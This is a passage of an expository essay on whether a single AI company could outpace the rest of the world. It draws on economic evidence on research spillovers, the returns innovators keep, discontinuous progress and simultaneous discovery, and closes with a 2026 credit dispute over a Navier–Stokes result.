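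Jones makes the same point about countries, noting that growth in Luxembourg and Singapore doesn't come only from what their own researchers invent. Both are among the richest countries in the world despite doing a tiny share of its research, because income per person depends on the ideas people can use, not on who found them.

But rivals can read the public stock too, so it gives the firm no lead over them. The firm's lead is the number of ideas it has that a follower lacks, which we can call its *idea lead*. If everything the firm discovers becomes public after a year, it has about 400 exclusive ideas at any time. The other 9,600 ideas it has contributed no longer give it an advantage.

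A smaller firm can easily have more ideas that nobody else has than a larger one. A firm with a tenth of a percent of the world's research effort finds 40 ideas a year. If it keeps each one secret for five years, it has 200 such ideas, while a firm ten times its size that publishes everything immediately has none.

The main gap in the argument from cumulative spending is that most research results are open to the leader and its followers alike, so they give neither an advantage. Any one AI company has paid for only a minute part of the world's research. That would mean a small lead if each firm had to rediscover everything for itself, but no firm does.

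The value of 400 exclusive ideas depends on their subject. They are negligible beside a million, but if all 400 concern training AI models, and everyone else has 2,000 up-to-date ideas on that subject, the firm knows a fifth more than its rivals about the thing they compete on. The firm also has to be able to use the ideas, since a better chip design is worth little to a company that can't get anyone to make the chip. A published idea may also give one firm an advantage if nobody else can afford to apply it. For example, few firms can pay for the computers needed to train a very large model, even though anyone can read how to do it.

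Rivals also keep secrets. If a hundred firms of equal size each keep their discoveries secret for a year, each has 400 ideas that the others lack, so none is ahead. Each also lacks the 39,600 ideas that the other 99 are keeping secret. A firm could therefore be ahead of each rival individually and still know far less than its rivals would if they pooled their knowledge, which competitors seldom do.

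Hanson's argument still has some force here, because a firm can't hide more than it has found. Even if our 1 percent firm hides everything it finds for five years, it will have only 2,000 exclusive ideas, while the rest of the world will have found almost 200,000. If all ideas were about equally valuable, it would be hard to see how the firm could outgrow everyone else combined. But ideas differ in value, and a firm might be lucky enough to find one worth more than thousands of others.

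### Do a few discoveries carry most of the value?

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when a large part of it comes in a few big steps, and he thinks this is rare. He offers several kinds of evidence in the 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, by AI Impacts. The few most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and this seems equally true in every academic field. The best locomotives of each period since about 1800 improved fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement. Big ideas also usually need many small ones before they work, as he had said of Engelbart's tools.

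The first transatlantic telegraph cable fits that last claim well. It opened in 1858 and cut the time to send a short message from many days to hours, but it failed within weeks, and there was no lasting cable until 1866.

Hanson accepts that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, was a lump, but he thinks it was no bigger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. He based his forecast of a century or more to human-level AI partly on this view, and that forecast now looks too long. His view of lumps could still be right, because AI can improve very fast if several companies each make many small improvements in quick succession.

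Citations are not a very good measure of value. They count how many researchers mention a paper, and a method that earns a company billions may get no more of them than one that earns nothing. Patents are closer to what matters here, though most earn their owners little and a few earn a great deal. Fort and colleagues separately count "breakthrough" patents, roughly those that differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. Firms with more than 10,000 workers have about 70 percent of these, nearly the same as in the 1970s, although their share of all patents fell by around ten percentage points. But there are many such firms, and the industries that produce breakthroughs have changed almost completely, with manufacturers' share falling from 73 percent to 12 percent.

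Suppose that ten of the year's 40,000 ideas carry half of the total value, so each is worth 5 percent of it. In most years the 1 percent firm finds none of the ten, and its discoveries are worth about half a percent of the world's total. It has roughly one chance in ten of finding at least one, and if it does, its discoveries that year are worth at least 5.5 percent, eleven times as much as usual. The firm's average share is still 1 percent, but unevenness gives it an occasional large lead instead of a small, steady one. If a hundred such firms are searching, some of them will have a large lead every year, though nobody could predict which.

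The most systematic evidence on how often progress jumps is the *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The investigation covers 38 historical trends, such as the longest bridge, the fastest Atlantic crossing and the power of explosives, and measures each advance in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record has been rising by two units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which the group calls a discontinuity of 95 years.

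Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one such jump, and these jumps made up 14 percent of a trend's total progress on average across all 38. AI Impacts had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the figure for technology in general is probably lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately estimates that about 4 technologies in 50, and possibly fewer, had a jump of this kind. Even in the trends that had one, about 60 percent of progress happened outside the jumps. This evidence favours Hanson, though very large jumps are still too common to dismiss.

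Neither of the two AI trends in the study jumped by even ten years' worth of progress. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an annual image-recognition contest, which a neural network called AlexNet won in 2012. AI Impacts had only two earlier years to compare that result with. AlexNet mattered far more than its score would suggest, because it persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks. A discovery can evidently be very valuable without causing a visible jump in the measure being recorded.

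Even if more computing power would help a field a great deal, a sudden jump in progress isn't necessarily likely. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that if extra hardware brings outsized gains, developers should already be using enormous amounts of it. The gains would be surprising only if the opportunity had appeared suddenly.

### Large leads, and how long they lasted

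Whether a jump in a record amounts to a lead depends on how soon others follow. In 1987 a new material raised the highest known superconducting temperature by the equivalent of 140 years of progress, but AI Impacts dates the next record to the same year.

Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case in which we know when the follower caught up. By AI Impacts' measure, they brought about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, so the *time lead*, meaning how long a follower needs to reach the leader's position, was four years. Spying helped to shorten it, as did the knowledge that a bomb was possible. The comparison with a small firm is imperfect, since the American project was one of the largest research efforts of its time, but the case shows that a very large advance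 can bring a lead of only a few years.

VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet for personal computers, is closer to the case of a small firm. Two programmers, who accounted for a negligible share of the world's research, even in software, wrote most of it, and it went on sale in 1979. More than 18 rivals were soon adding their own features, according to Ando and colleagues, and nobody knew which features would matter until Lotus released its spreadsheet in 1983 and soon replaced VisiCalc as market leader. VisiCalc's lead also lasted about four years. Rivals could see what the program did by buying a copy, and the hard part was making the many small choices that came after the first idea.

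These cases are famous because the discoveries were large. Thousands of other small teams had a good idea and gained no notable lead. These examples therefore show that a small share of research can produce a large lead, but they give little evidence of how often it does.

A large lead can last longer if it helps the firm grow. Bloom and colleagues estimate that Intel did 0.4 percent of the chip industry's research in 1971, when it released the first commercial microprocessor. By the 1990s it was the world's largest chipmaker. From 1971 to 2014, its research effort on chips grew about 350-fold while the whole industry's grew 18-fold, so it stayed near the front by doing a much larger share of the industry's research.

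## How much of what a firm learns ends up benefiting others?

How long a firm can stay ahead depends on how soon its rivals learn what it knows. In the 1980s, competitors of American firms learned how a new product worked within about a year, on average. More recent estimates suggest that an extra dollar of research is worth about four times as much to society as to the firm that pays for it. A firm's research can benefit other people without teaching them anything, so these figures measure different things, though they are often quoted as if they measured the same one.

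Suppose a bakery finds a method that cuts the cost of making a loaf from $5 to $4. If a competitor learns the method, knowledge has spilled over. If the bakery lowers its price from $5 to $4.10, customers save 90 cents a loaf. Either can happen without the other. The bakery might lower its price to win business from restaurants while keeping the method secret, or a competitor might learn the method but lack the oven to use it. *R&D Spillovers, Appropriability and R&D Intensity*, a study based on survey data, similarly distinguishes between a firm's ability to protect its profits and the flow of research information between rivals.

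Hanson's claim that results spread is about knowledge of how to make a product, not the benefits of using it. A bakery that sells cheap bread makes the town richer, but it doesn't help other bakeries catch up unless they learn the recipe. The distinction is less clear when the product is a research tool. A company that rents a rival's AI model to write code can do research faster without knowing how the model works.

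### How knowledge gets out

Firms publish some of their results themselves, and employees take other results with them when they change jobs. A company that builds ovens for ten bakeries sees what each one asks for and can offer the best ideas to the other nine. Competitors also buy products and take them apart.

Engineers also talk to one another, for reasons von Hippel (1988) sets out in *The Sources of Innovation*. Much specialised know-how is never published, and working it out in-house can be slow and expensive. An engineer who needs it has good reason to ask someone who already has it, and that person often works for a competitor.

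In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic study of how fast such information leaks, using data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months, and they generally learned how a new product or process worked within about a year. If a product takes three years to develop, rivals will usually hear of the plan by the time the work is half done. The imaginary firm with 400 discoveries a year kept them to itself for twelve months, which is about typical by this standard.

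These are averages from firms of forty years ago, and the same delay matters more in some industries than in others. A one-year lead is short in steel but long in AI if the best training methods go out of date in two years.

Even when firms know about an innovation, they may take years to adopt it. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, a review of the field, Mansfield reports that important new techniques generally took more than ten years to reach all the major American firms in coal, steel, railways and brewing, counting from the first commercial use, when the technique was hardly a secret. The speed depended partly on how profitable the technique was and how much a firm had to invest to adopt it. However, these figures measure how long the slowest major firm took, and a leader has more reason to worry about the fastest.

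### Why some rivals learn more than others

A competitor may have the information but be unable to understand it. A firm's ability to understand and use knowledge produced elsewhere, called its *absorptive capacity*, depends on its own research. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal made this argument in 1989, as Barabuffi, Cricchio and colleagues (2026) recount in *The network advantage*. Research therefore helps a firm use other people's results as well as produce its own. A bakery with a chemist on its staff can use a paper on yeast enzymes that would not help a bakery without one.

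A simple way to write this is:

usable new knowledge = own results + absorptive capacity × results that leak from others

In an invented example, a firm finds 400 results a year, 20,000 leak from everyone else, and the firm can use a tenth of those, so it gains 2,400 usable results. If it halves its research, finds 200 results, and can use only a twentieth of what leaks, it gains 1,200. It loses 200 results of its own and 1,000 of other people's. This illustrates why a firm can't simply close its laboratory and rely on its competitors' research.

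Mansfield found that firms that spend a lot on research tend to be quick to adopt technology that others developed. Similarly, countries that spend a lot on research in an industry tend to start making its new products early, even when someone else invented them. He described research as a window on what others are doing.

Absorptive capacity makes Hanson's argument stronger when applied to the leader's closest competitors and weaker when applied to everyone else. Close competitors do similar research and can use nearly everything that leaks, while most firms have no direct use for an AI company's training methods.

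### How economists measure spillovers

Economists can't directly count the ideas that spread from one firm to others, so they test whether firms do better when other firms working on similar technology do more research. They usually measure similarity with a method Adam Jaffe proposed in 1986, which Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen explain in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (2018).

The American patent office sorts patents into several hundred classes, of which Lucking and colleagues use 426. For each firm, one calculates the share of its patents in each class. If *a* stands for firm A's share in a class and *b* for firm B's, then:

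closeness = sum of (*a* × *b*) ÷ √(sum of *a*² × sum of *b*²)

where each sum runs over all the classes. The result is 1 if the two firms divide their patents in the same proportions and 0 if they have no class in common. If firm A has half its patents in chips and half in software, and all of firm B's are in chips, their closeness is 0.5 ÷ √0.5, or about 0.71.

The next step is to add up other firms' research stocks, each multiplied by its closeness to firm A. If firm B has a research stock of $10 billion, it contributes $7.1 billion to the pool A might learn from. A drug company with $50 billion in research stock but no patents in chips or software contributes nothing.

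That zero is a weakness, because work in one class can help with work in another. A newer version of the measure, the Mahalanobis version, treats two classes as related if the same firms often patent in both. It raises the estimated effects on firms' market value by about 60 percent, so the estimated size of spillovers depends a good deal on how one measures the closeness of firms' research.

Spillovers are also hard to measure because when a competitor improves its product, a firm may learn something but lose customers. A study that sees only the net effect will understate how much knowledge has spilled over. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, separated the two effects by measuring how close firms are in technology, using patents as Jaffe did, and how close they are in the market, using the industries in which they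 make their sales. Some firms are close in one way but not the other. For example, a bakery and a brewery both study yeast but don't compete for customers, while a bakery and a maker of rice cakes compete for customers but have little technology in common.

It is hard to tell whether one firm's research makes other firms more productive, because a promising technology might lead every firm in a field to spend more on research and also raise their productivity, even if none of them learned from the others. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which push some firms to do more research for reasons unrelated to the promise of their field.

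They concluded that knowledge spillovers outweigh the sales lost to rivals, and that the return to society from research is at least twice the return to the firm that does it. They also found lower social returns from small firms' research, because small firms tend to work in technological niches where few others can use the results. A large AI company's research is at the other extreme, since many well-funded competitors work on almost the same problems.

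### Private and social returns

Lucking and colleagues repeated the work with data up to 2015 and nearly three times as many firms. When the research stock of a firm's technological neighbours was 10 percent larger, the firm's sales were about 2.3 percent higher with the same staff and equipment. A 10 percent increase in the firm's own research stock raised sales by less than 0.2 percent. Dollar for dollar, though, a firm's own research raised its sales far more, because 10 percent of the neighbours' research is a much larger sum. The median firm had a research stock of $43 million and a pool of about $51 billion to learn from.

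From these estimates Lucking and colleagues calculated two rates of return. The *private return* is what an extra dollar in the research stock earns for the firm each year, and the *social return* is what it adds to the output of all firms together. Both depend on the ratio of sales to research stock, which is 2.345 for the median firm:

social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 percent

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6 percent

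The 0.015 is the effect of a firm's research on its own output, and the 0.231 is the effect on its technological neighbours. The 0.043 is business the firm takes from competitors, which benefits the firm but not society. So of the 13.6 cents a firm earns on each extra dollar, about 10 come at its competitors' expense and only 3.5 come from producing more.

The earlier paper put the social return at 55.0 percent and the private return at 20.7 percent, so the ratio between them rose from about three to about four. The social return has been steady, but the trend in the private return is less certain. Ando and colleagues found rising returns among American manufacturers.

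Both calculations assume that all firms are equally large and equally connected, which is far from true of an industry with a few giants. The tax method also gives mixed support, slightly raising the estimated effect of neighbours' research on productivity but cutting the effect on market value by two-thirds. Lucking and colleagues suspect that investors sometimes become enthusiastic about a whole field, which would raise share prices and research budgets together. The productivity figures are the better guide to what firms learn.

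### What customers get

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) point out in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* that a firm must keep enough of the returns to make its research worthwhile, but consumers gain more if competitors can imitate and improve on the result. The share of an innovation's value that the innovator keeps is its *appropriability*.

One way to estimate this share is to study individual innovations. In *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*, Mansfield explains how to do this for a new product that lowers other firms' costs. The social benefit is what customers gain from the lower price, plus the profits of the innovator and any imitators, minus the profit the displaced product would have earned. Mansfield and colleagues applied this method to 17 fairly ordinary industrial innovations in 1977, and the National Science Foundation then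 commissioned Nathan Associates and Foster Associates to do the same for 20 innovations each.

| Study | What it covers | Private return | Social return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield | 17 innovations, median | 25% | 56% |
| Nathan Associates | 20 innovations, median | 36% | 70% |
| Foster Associates | 20 innovations, median | 24% | 99% |
| Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen | an extra dollar of research at listed firms | 20.7% | 55.0% |
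| Lucking and colleagues | an extra dollar of research at listed firms | 13.6% | 57.7% |

The first and fourth rows measure different things, though their results look similar. Mansfield's 56 percent includes the savings of customers who learned nothing about the technology, while the estimate in the fourth row comes from the output of firms that work on similar technology.

Many of the innovations in Mansfield's sample made little or no money for the firms that introduced them, but their social returns also tended to be very high. The gap between social and private returns seemed to be wider for more important innovations and for those that competitors could imitate cheaply. If that holds for AI, a firm will capture a smaller share of the value of a big breakthrough than of a small one. But the test used about 20 innovations, and there are clear exceptions, such as nylon, which Du Pont's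 competitors would have found extremely difficult to imitate legally. Mansfield called studies of this kind "very frail reeds" on which to base policy.

### Nordhaus's two percent

The best-known estimate of how much innovators keep is much lower. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2004) put their share of the total gain at 2.2 percent. He used figures for the whole American economy outside farming, not for particular inventions.

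In Nordhaus's model, a firm that lowers its costs keeps a fraction α (alpha) of the saving as profit and passes the rest on to customers. That fraction shrinks at a yearly rate λ (not the λ used for duplicated research in the previous section) as patents expire, competitors imitate, and something better comes along. If α is 7 percent and λ is 20 percent, the bakery that cut its costs from $5 to $4 a loaf sells the loaf for $4.07 at first. It keeps a little under 6 cents of the dollar saved after one year, and about one cent after ten.

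An economy has many such innovations at once, some new and some nearly used up. If productivity grows at a steady rate *h*, the profits from all of them add up to a margin over costs of:

profit margin = α × *h* ÷ (λ − *h*)

With productivity growth of 1.3 percent a year, that is 0.07 × 0.013 ÷ 0.187, or about half a percent. *h* appears in the denominator because costs used to be higher, so a given percentage saving made some years ago is larger relative to today's costs.

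The formula implies that if innovators keep a large part of what they create, profits should rise noticeably when productivity grows quickly. Nordhaus compared profits and productivity growth from 1948 to 2001 in eight ways and found a weak link, which implies that innovators at first keep about 6 to 10 percent of the gain. He settled on 7 percent. Their share then shrinks while customers go on paying less, so innovators end up with a smaller part of the total gain. Nordhaus put that part at 2.2 percent, assuming economic growth of 3 percent and discounting future profits at 10 percent a year. Across all his estimates, it ranges from 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

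Nordhaus could not estimate the decay rate from the same data, so he took 20 percent from studies of how long firms go on paying to renew their patents. Other rates give quite different starting shares:

| Assumed yearly decay | Share of the gain kept at first | Innovators' extra profit as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% to 5.2% | 0.22% to 0.79% |
| 20% | 5.9% to 10.4% | 0.42% to 0.74% |
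| 30% | 9.9% to 15.7% | 0.45% to 0.72% |
| 40% | 13.7% to 20.9% | 0.47% to 0.71% |

The last column hardly changes. The data show roughly how much extra profit innovators make in total, but they are consistent with either a large profit that vanishes quickly or a small one that lasts. The 7 percent figure therefore depends mostly on the assumed decay rate, and the small total is the more reliable finding.

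Nordhaus counts only the profit that innovators earn above the normal return on their investment, allowing for risk. If an AI company spends $20 billion on research, its investors require a 10 percent return, and the research brings in $23 billion a year later, only $1 billion counts. Its researchers' salaries are a cost, so they don't count.

This does much to reconcile 2.2 percent with the much higher private returns in the other studies. Lucking and colleagues estimate that an extra dollar of research earns the firm 13.6 cents a year. If 10 cents of that is the ordinary cost of capital, the remaining 3.6 cents are about 6 percent of the social return. The 2 percent of value that innovators are said to keep is on top of getting their money back with a normal profit.

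The average also covers very different cases. Drug companies keep a substantial part of the value of a new medicine while its patent lasts, whereas farming has become far more productive without making farmers or farm equipment makers especially profitable. Nobody could charge for some of the gains in the calculation, such as those from better weather forecasts. A firm might therefore keep much more than 2 percent of the value of its own inventions even if the national figure is right. Trade complicates the estimate further, since foreign inventions raise American productivity and American inventions help foreigners.

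A writer at Econlib (2004) was not surprised that the estimate was as low as 2.2 percent, because corporate profits are only 10 or 15 percent of national income and much of that is a return on ordinary plant and equipment. But he doubted that anyone should treat the figure as exact, and would have preferred a range.

Nordhaus used his result to explain the technology bubble of the late 1990s. Shares in computer, software and communications firms had risen by nearly $6 trillion, which might have made sense if those firms could keep most of the gains from very fast productivity growth. He calculated that if they kept 7 percent, the increase should have been about $410 billion. His revised paper, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), adds estimates for major industries and still finds that producers captured only a tiny fraction of the gains. The new title refers to an alchemist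 who learns to make gold and counts his fortune at the old price of gold. Investors as a group overpaid in the 1990s, but a few firms can keep a large share of the gains even when the average share is low. The boom also produced Amazon and Google, which are now among the largest spenders on research.

Nordhaus's estimate is relevant to Hanson's argument more for how money spreads than for how knowledge does. A firm that passes most of its gains on to customers makes the rest of the world richer as it grows, and has less profit to spend on extending its lead. But its competitors might know no more about its methods than before.

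### Are followers falling further behind?

Some economists think knowledge spreads less well than it used to. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates modelled industries in which a leader and a follower compete, and asked what could have caused several American trends of recent decades, including rising market concentration, higher profits and fewer new firms. Slower diffusion of knowledge from leaders to followers fitted these trends best. Researchers at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that the productivity gap between the top 5 percent of firms in each industry and the rest had widened since the early 2000s.

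Neither result comes from directly observing how knowledge spreads. Akcigit and Ates infer slower diffusion because it would explain the trends, but a cause missing from their model might also explain them. A productivity gap can widen for reasons unrelated to secrecy. For example, a large firm can spread the cost of expensive software over more sales than a small one can.

Lucking and colleagues measured spillovers more directly and found that firms benefited about as much from their neighbours' research in 2015 as in the late 1980s, apart from a rise around the time of the technology boom. The apparent conflict with the other two studies may come from their different samples. Lucking and colleagues studied listed companies that held patents and so had a good deal of absorptive capacity, whereas the OECD's laggards include many firms that do no research. Knowledge could be spreading as well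 as ever among the strong firms while the others fall behind.

Evidence from China fits this reading. Barabuffi and colleagues studied 26 Chinese regions from 2006 to 2020 to see whether co-writing AI papers with researchers elsewhere led a region to file more AI patents. It did, but almost all the benefit went to regions where private Chinese companies did most of the high-technology research. Regions where state-owned or foreign-owned firms dominated gained practically nothing. The study is about regions, so it can't show which firms learned what, but it does suggest that openly published science can widen a gap if only some readers can use it.

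### AI knowledge that changes employers

The most direct evidence on AI concerns people who change jobs. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, identified some 1.2 million AI workers in about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023, using job titles and descriptions. They then traced these workers' moves into 3,502 listed companies. To estimate how much AI knowledge each company's recruits might have brought, they calculated the share of AI specialists in the workforces of the firms it had hired from.

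Wang and colleagues found that companies that hired from firms with more AI specialists were more productive. They put the contribution to productivity at around 0.5 percent, compared with 2 to 3 percent in earlier studies of ordinary information technology. Per worker, however, they describe AI spillovers as two to three times larger, because AI workers are only about 0.2 percent of the workforce, compared with about 2 percent for information technology workers.

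The benefit came mainly from recruits who had worked at firms with few layers of management, or at firms that tested new products quickly and often. Once Wang and colleagues allowed for either trait, the number of AI specialists at a recruit's old employer no longer made a clear difference. People from such firms seem to have had broader jobs and to have learned more that was useful elsewhere. If so, an AI company that divides its research into narrow, separate jobs might lose less when someone leaves, but its own staff would also learn less from one another.

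Better-run companies may be better at attracting people from good employers, which would make hiring look more useful than it is. Wang and colleagues tried to allow for this by using differences in how strictly state courts enforce agreements not to join a competitor, and the results were in the same direction. However, most people in their data apply AI in ordinary businesses, and very few have designed a leading model.

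Companies pay a great deal for those few researchers. Meta reportedly offered some leading AI researchers between $200 million and $500 million in 2025. At these prices the knowledge is hardly a spillover any more, because much of its value goes to the researcher instead of the new employer. The old employer loses the researcher's work as well as a secret. The knowledge also does not always become established at the new firm. In October 2025, Meta cut more than 600 jobs from its AI division.

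## Would someone else have made the same discovery?

A firm whose staff never publish, talk or leave can still lose its lead, because a rival may make the same discoveries independently. Charles Darwin had been working on natural selection for about twenty years when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay in 1858 with much the same theory. In 1876 Elisha Gray and Alexander Graham Bell both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day. *Simultaneous invention* means that two or more people or firms make the same discovery independently at about the same time. If it is common, many firms will reach the same results even when nothing leaks, which helps Hanson's argument a good deal. It seems to be common for discoveries that many people are looking for, but there is much less evidence for other discoveries.

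### The lists

*Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 article by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The list includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), oxygen (Scheele and Priestley) and sunspots (four astronomers, around 1611). Ogburn and Thomas reasoned that inventors combine things their culture already has. Once people have boats and steam engines, somebody will put an engine in a boat, and a large population always contains enough able people to do it.

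The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that every discovery could potentially be made independently by more than one person. He examined 264 cases of multiple discovery, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and two had nine. Many duplicates leave no trace because scientists drop a project when someone else publishes first. Others go unpublished. Henry Cavendish worked out the law of electrical force now named after Coulomb, but his notes came to light only a century later.

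Merton also recorded the time between discoveries. Only about a fifth of his cases fell within a single year, and in about a third the gap was ten years or more. A historian may reasonably call two discoveries a decade apart "multiple", but a company would still consider a ten-year lead over its nearest rival significant.

The legal scholar Mark Lemley applied the argument to patents in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). He argued that Edison found a better filament for a light bulb that William Sawyer and Albon Man had already developed, and that others soon built better aircraft than the Wright brothers. Lemley concluded that two or more teams invented almost every significant technology at nearly the same time. The exceptions tend to be accidental discoveries, presumably because nobody else was in a position to make them.

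John Howells and Ron Katznelson replied that Lemley had misread the history. Edison's high-resistance filament made it practical to light a whole district from one power station, and the earlier bulbs did not. Whether Edison duplicated Sawyer and Man therefore depends on whether the invention is "an electric bulb" or "a bulb that works on a network". The older lists have the same problem, because more people count as having made a discovery when it is described more loosely. Thomas Kuhn studied a dozen men whom historians credit with discovering the conservation of energy between about 1830 and 1850, and found that they had not really discovered the same thing. Each had some of the pieces.

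Historians also look much harder for duplicates of famous discoveries, such as calculus, than of obscure ones, so famous discoveries are much more likely to appear on the lists. This makes duplication look more common than it is, while the abandoned projects Merton described make it look rarer. Nobody knows which error is larger.

### Ripe ideas, many searchers or luck

Ogburn and Thomas thought that ideas become ripe, meaning that a discovery follows once its ingredients exist. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued in 1979 that chance alone explains why people independently make the same discovery. If many people try, two will sometimes succeed, even if each has little chance.

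If many people search and each has a small chance, the number who succeed follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution:

chance of exactly *k* discoverers = μ^*k* × e^(−μ) ÷ *k*!

Here μ (mu) is the average number of discoverers per possible discovery, e is about 2.718, and *k*! is *k* × (*k* − 1) × ... × 1. According to the formula, discoveries with three discoverers should be μ/3 times as common as those with two.

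Simonton collected 579 cases, of which 449 had two discoverers, 104 had three, 18 had four, seven had five and one had eight. The ratio of 104 to 449 implies a μ of about 0.7. The formula then predicts 18 cases with four discoverers, which matches Simonton's count, and two or three with five, compared with the actual seven. This is a good fit for such a simple model, and it is awkward for the ripeness theory, because if discoveries were inevitable, one would expect many more of them to have four, five or six discoverers.

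It also poses a problem for Hanson. With μ at 0.7, about half of all possible discoveries go unmade in the period, 35 percent are made by one discoverer and 16 percent by more than one. So roughly 69 percent of the discoveries made have only one discoverer, and a firm that kept such a discovery secret would have it to itself.

That 69 percent is an extrapolation, though. The lists contain no discoveries with a single finder, so their number has to be estimated with a formula, and other formulas fit the listed discoveries about as well. The same calculation predicts 11 discoveries with four finders on Merton's list, but there were 17. We would expect such a difference if some problems attract far more searchers than others. Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner pointed out in the 1980s that news of a discovery also stops people from searching, so the record understates how many people would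 eventually have made the same discovery.

In this model, doubling the number of searchers raises μ from 0.7 to 1.4 and lowers the share of discoveries with only one finder from 69 to 46 percent. AI companies now run thousands of AI agents on a single problem. But a thousand copies of one model may try much the same things, in which case they are equivalent to far fewer than a thousand searchers.

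### Better measurements

Michaël Bikard has found a way to collect duplicate discoveries without relying on famous cases. When two teams publish the same result at about the same time, later papers tend to cite both in the same bracket nearly every time. A computer can search millions of papers for such pairs. Bikard used some of them to compare discoveries that a university team and a company team had both made. He found that inventors were about 23 percent less likely to cite the university's paper in their patents, so the effect of an idea apparently depends on where it appears.

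Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein have the cleanest evidence that duplicate discoveries are independent. They study structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. If two teams deposit the same structure before the archive releases either, neither can have copied it from the other's published work. Hill and Stein found that the team that came second was only about 2.5 percent less likely to publish at all and received about a fifth fewer citations. The second team loses some credit but knows the structure just as well as the first, whereas a runner-up fares much worse under patent law.

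Hill and Stein also found that the most promising proteins attract more competing teams, which work faster and less carefully. This makes it harder for a firm to get ahead, because the discoveries that would give it the largest lead are the ones most rivals are looking for. But this is true only when researchers can tell in advance what is promising. Structural biologists can, because they know which proteins matter. A firm with an idea that everyone else thinks is hopeless may have years to work on it without competition.

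### How long a discovery stays exclusive

Suppose a firm has made a discovery and five rivals are looking for the same thing. Each has a 20 percent yearly rate of finding it, which means that a rival would take five years on average. If they search independently, their rates add up:

combined rate = 5 × 0.2 = 1 a year

expected exclusive period = 1 ÷ combined rate = 1 year

With ten such rivals, the combined rate is 2 a year and the expected exclusive period is six months. The chance that the firm still has the discovery to itself after *t* years is e^(−combined rate × *t*). With five rivals, that chance is 37 percent after one year and 5 percent after three.

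The imaginary firm that makes 400 discoveries a year had an idea lead of about 400 because its secrets lasted a year. If leaks and rediscovery each end secrets at a rate of 1 a year, the combined rate is 2 a year, so secrets last half a year on average and the idea lead falls to about 200.

This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that rivals succeed or fail independently, and often they don't. Five rivals who read the same papers and run the same experiments may all succeed in the same week, in which case five are no faster than one. Or they may all depend on one method that has an even chance of being able to reach the result. If each rival's rate is 40 percent when the method can reach it and zero when it can't, the average is still 20 percent, but there is an even chance that nobody ever catches up. Rivals may also be unable to start until they get an input they lack, such as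 a large supply of chips.

| Rivals | Still exclusive after 1 year | Still exclusive after 3 years | Average exclusive period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, independent | 37% | 5% | 1 year |
| Ten, independent | 14% | 0.2% | 6 months |
| Five who always succeed together | 82% | 55% | 5 years |
| Five with one method that may not work | 57% | 50% | no finite average |
| Five who lack an input for two years | 100% | 37% | 3 years |

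The fourth row assumes that the leader used a different method from its rivals. If it used the same method, its success proves to them that the method works. Each rival's rate is then 40 percent, and the expected exclusive period falls to six months. Similarity among rivals' methods therefore protects the leader only if its own method was different. The leading AI companies hire from one another and train broadly similar models, so for much of their work the shared-method case is probably closer to the truth.

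News that a discovery exists can shorten the leader's exclusive period further, even if rivals don't know how it was done. If a rumour leads five rivals to put five times as much effort into a problem, and their rates of discovery rise in proportion, the expected period drops from a year to about ten weeks.

The leader also keeps its advantage over most rivals when it first loses exclusivity. When the first of the five independent rivals succeeds, the other four are still without the discovery. If everyone keeps their results secret, the last of them takes more than eleven years on average to make it.

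### Parallel discoveries by AI companies

AI companies produced several apparent duplicate discoveries in 2026, most of them in mathematics. The best documented and most bitterly disputed case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with him privately, took up a version of the question in which an outside force pushes the fluid. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* reports that, by Buckmaster's account, they had blow-up results for two related sets of equations on August 15 and had checked them by computer a week later.

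OpenAI began its own effort on September 1, after hearing a rumour that it later linked to Alpöge and Buckmaster. Its agents reached a solution for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves about 88 hours after the first agent started. OpenAI announced the result 12 hours after the pair announced theirs, according to Quanta Magazine.

Buckmaster suspects that more than a rumour reached OpenAI. According to Scientific American, he alleges that the company already had a team on the problem and turned to the version with an outside force after learning of his work. In a statement quoted in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*, he wrote that almost nobody else he knew of was using that approach. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI says it did not look at the pair's user data. The company thinks it unlikely, but can't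 rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, says the two approaches appear to be different.

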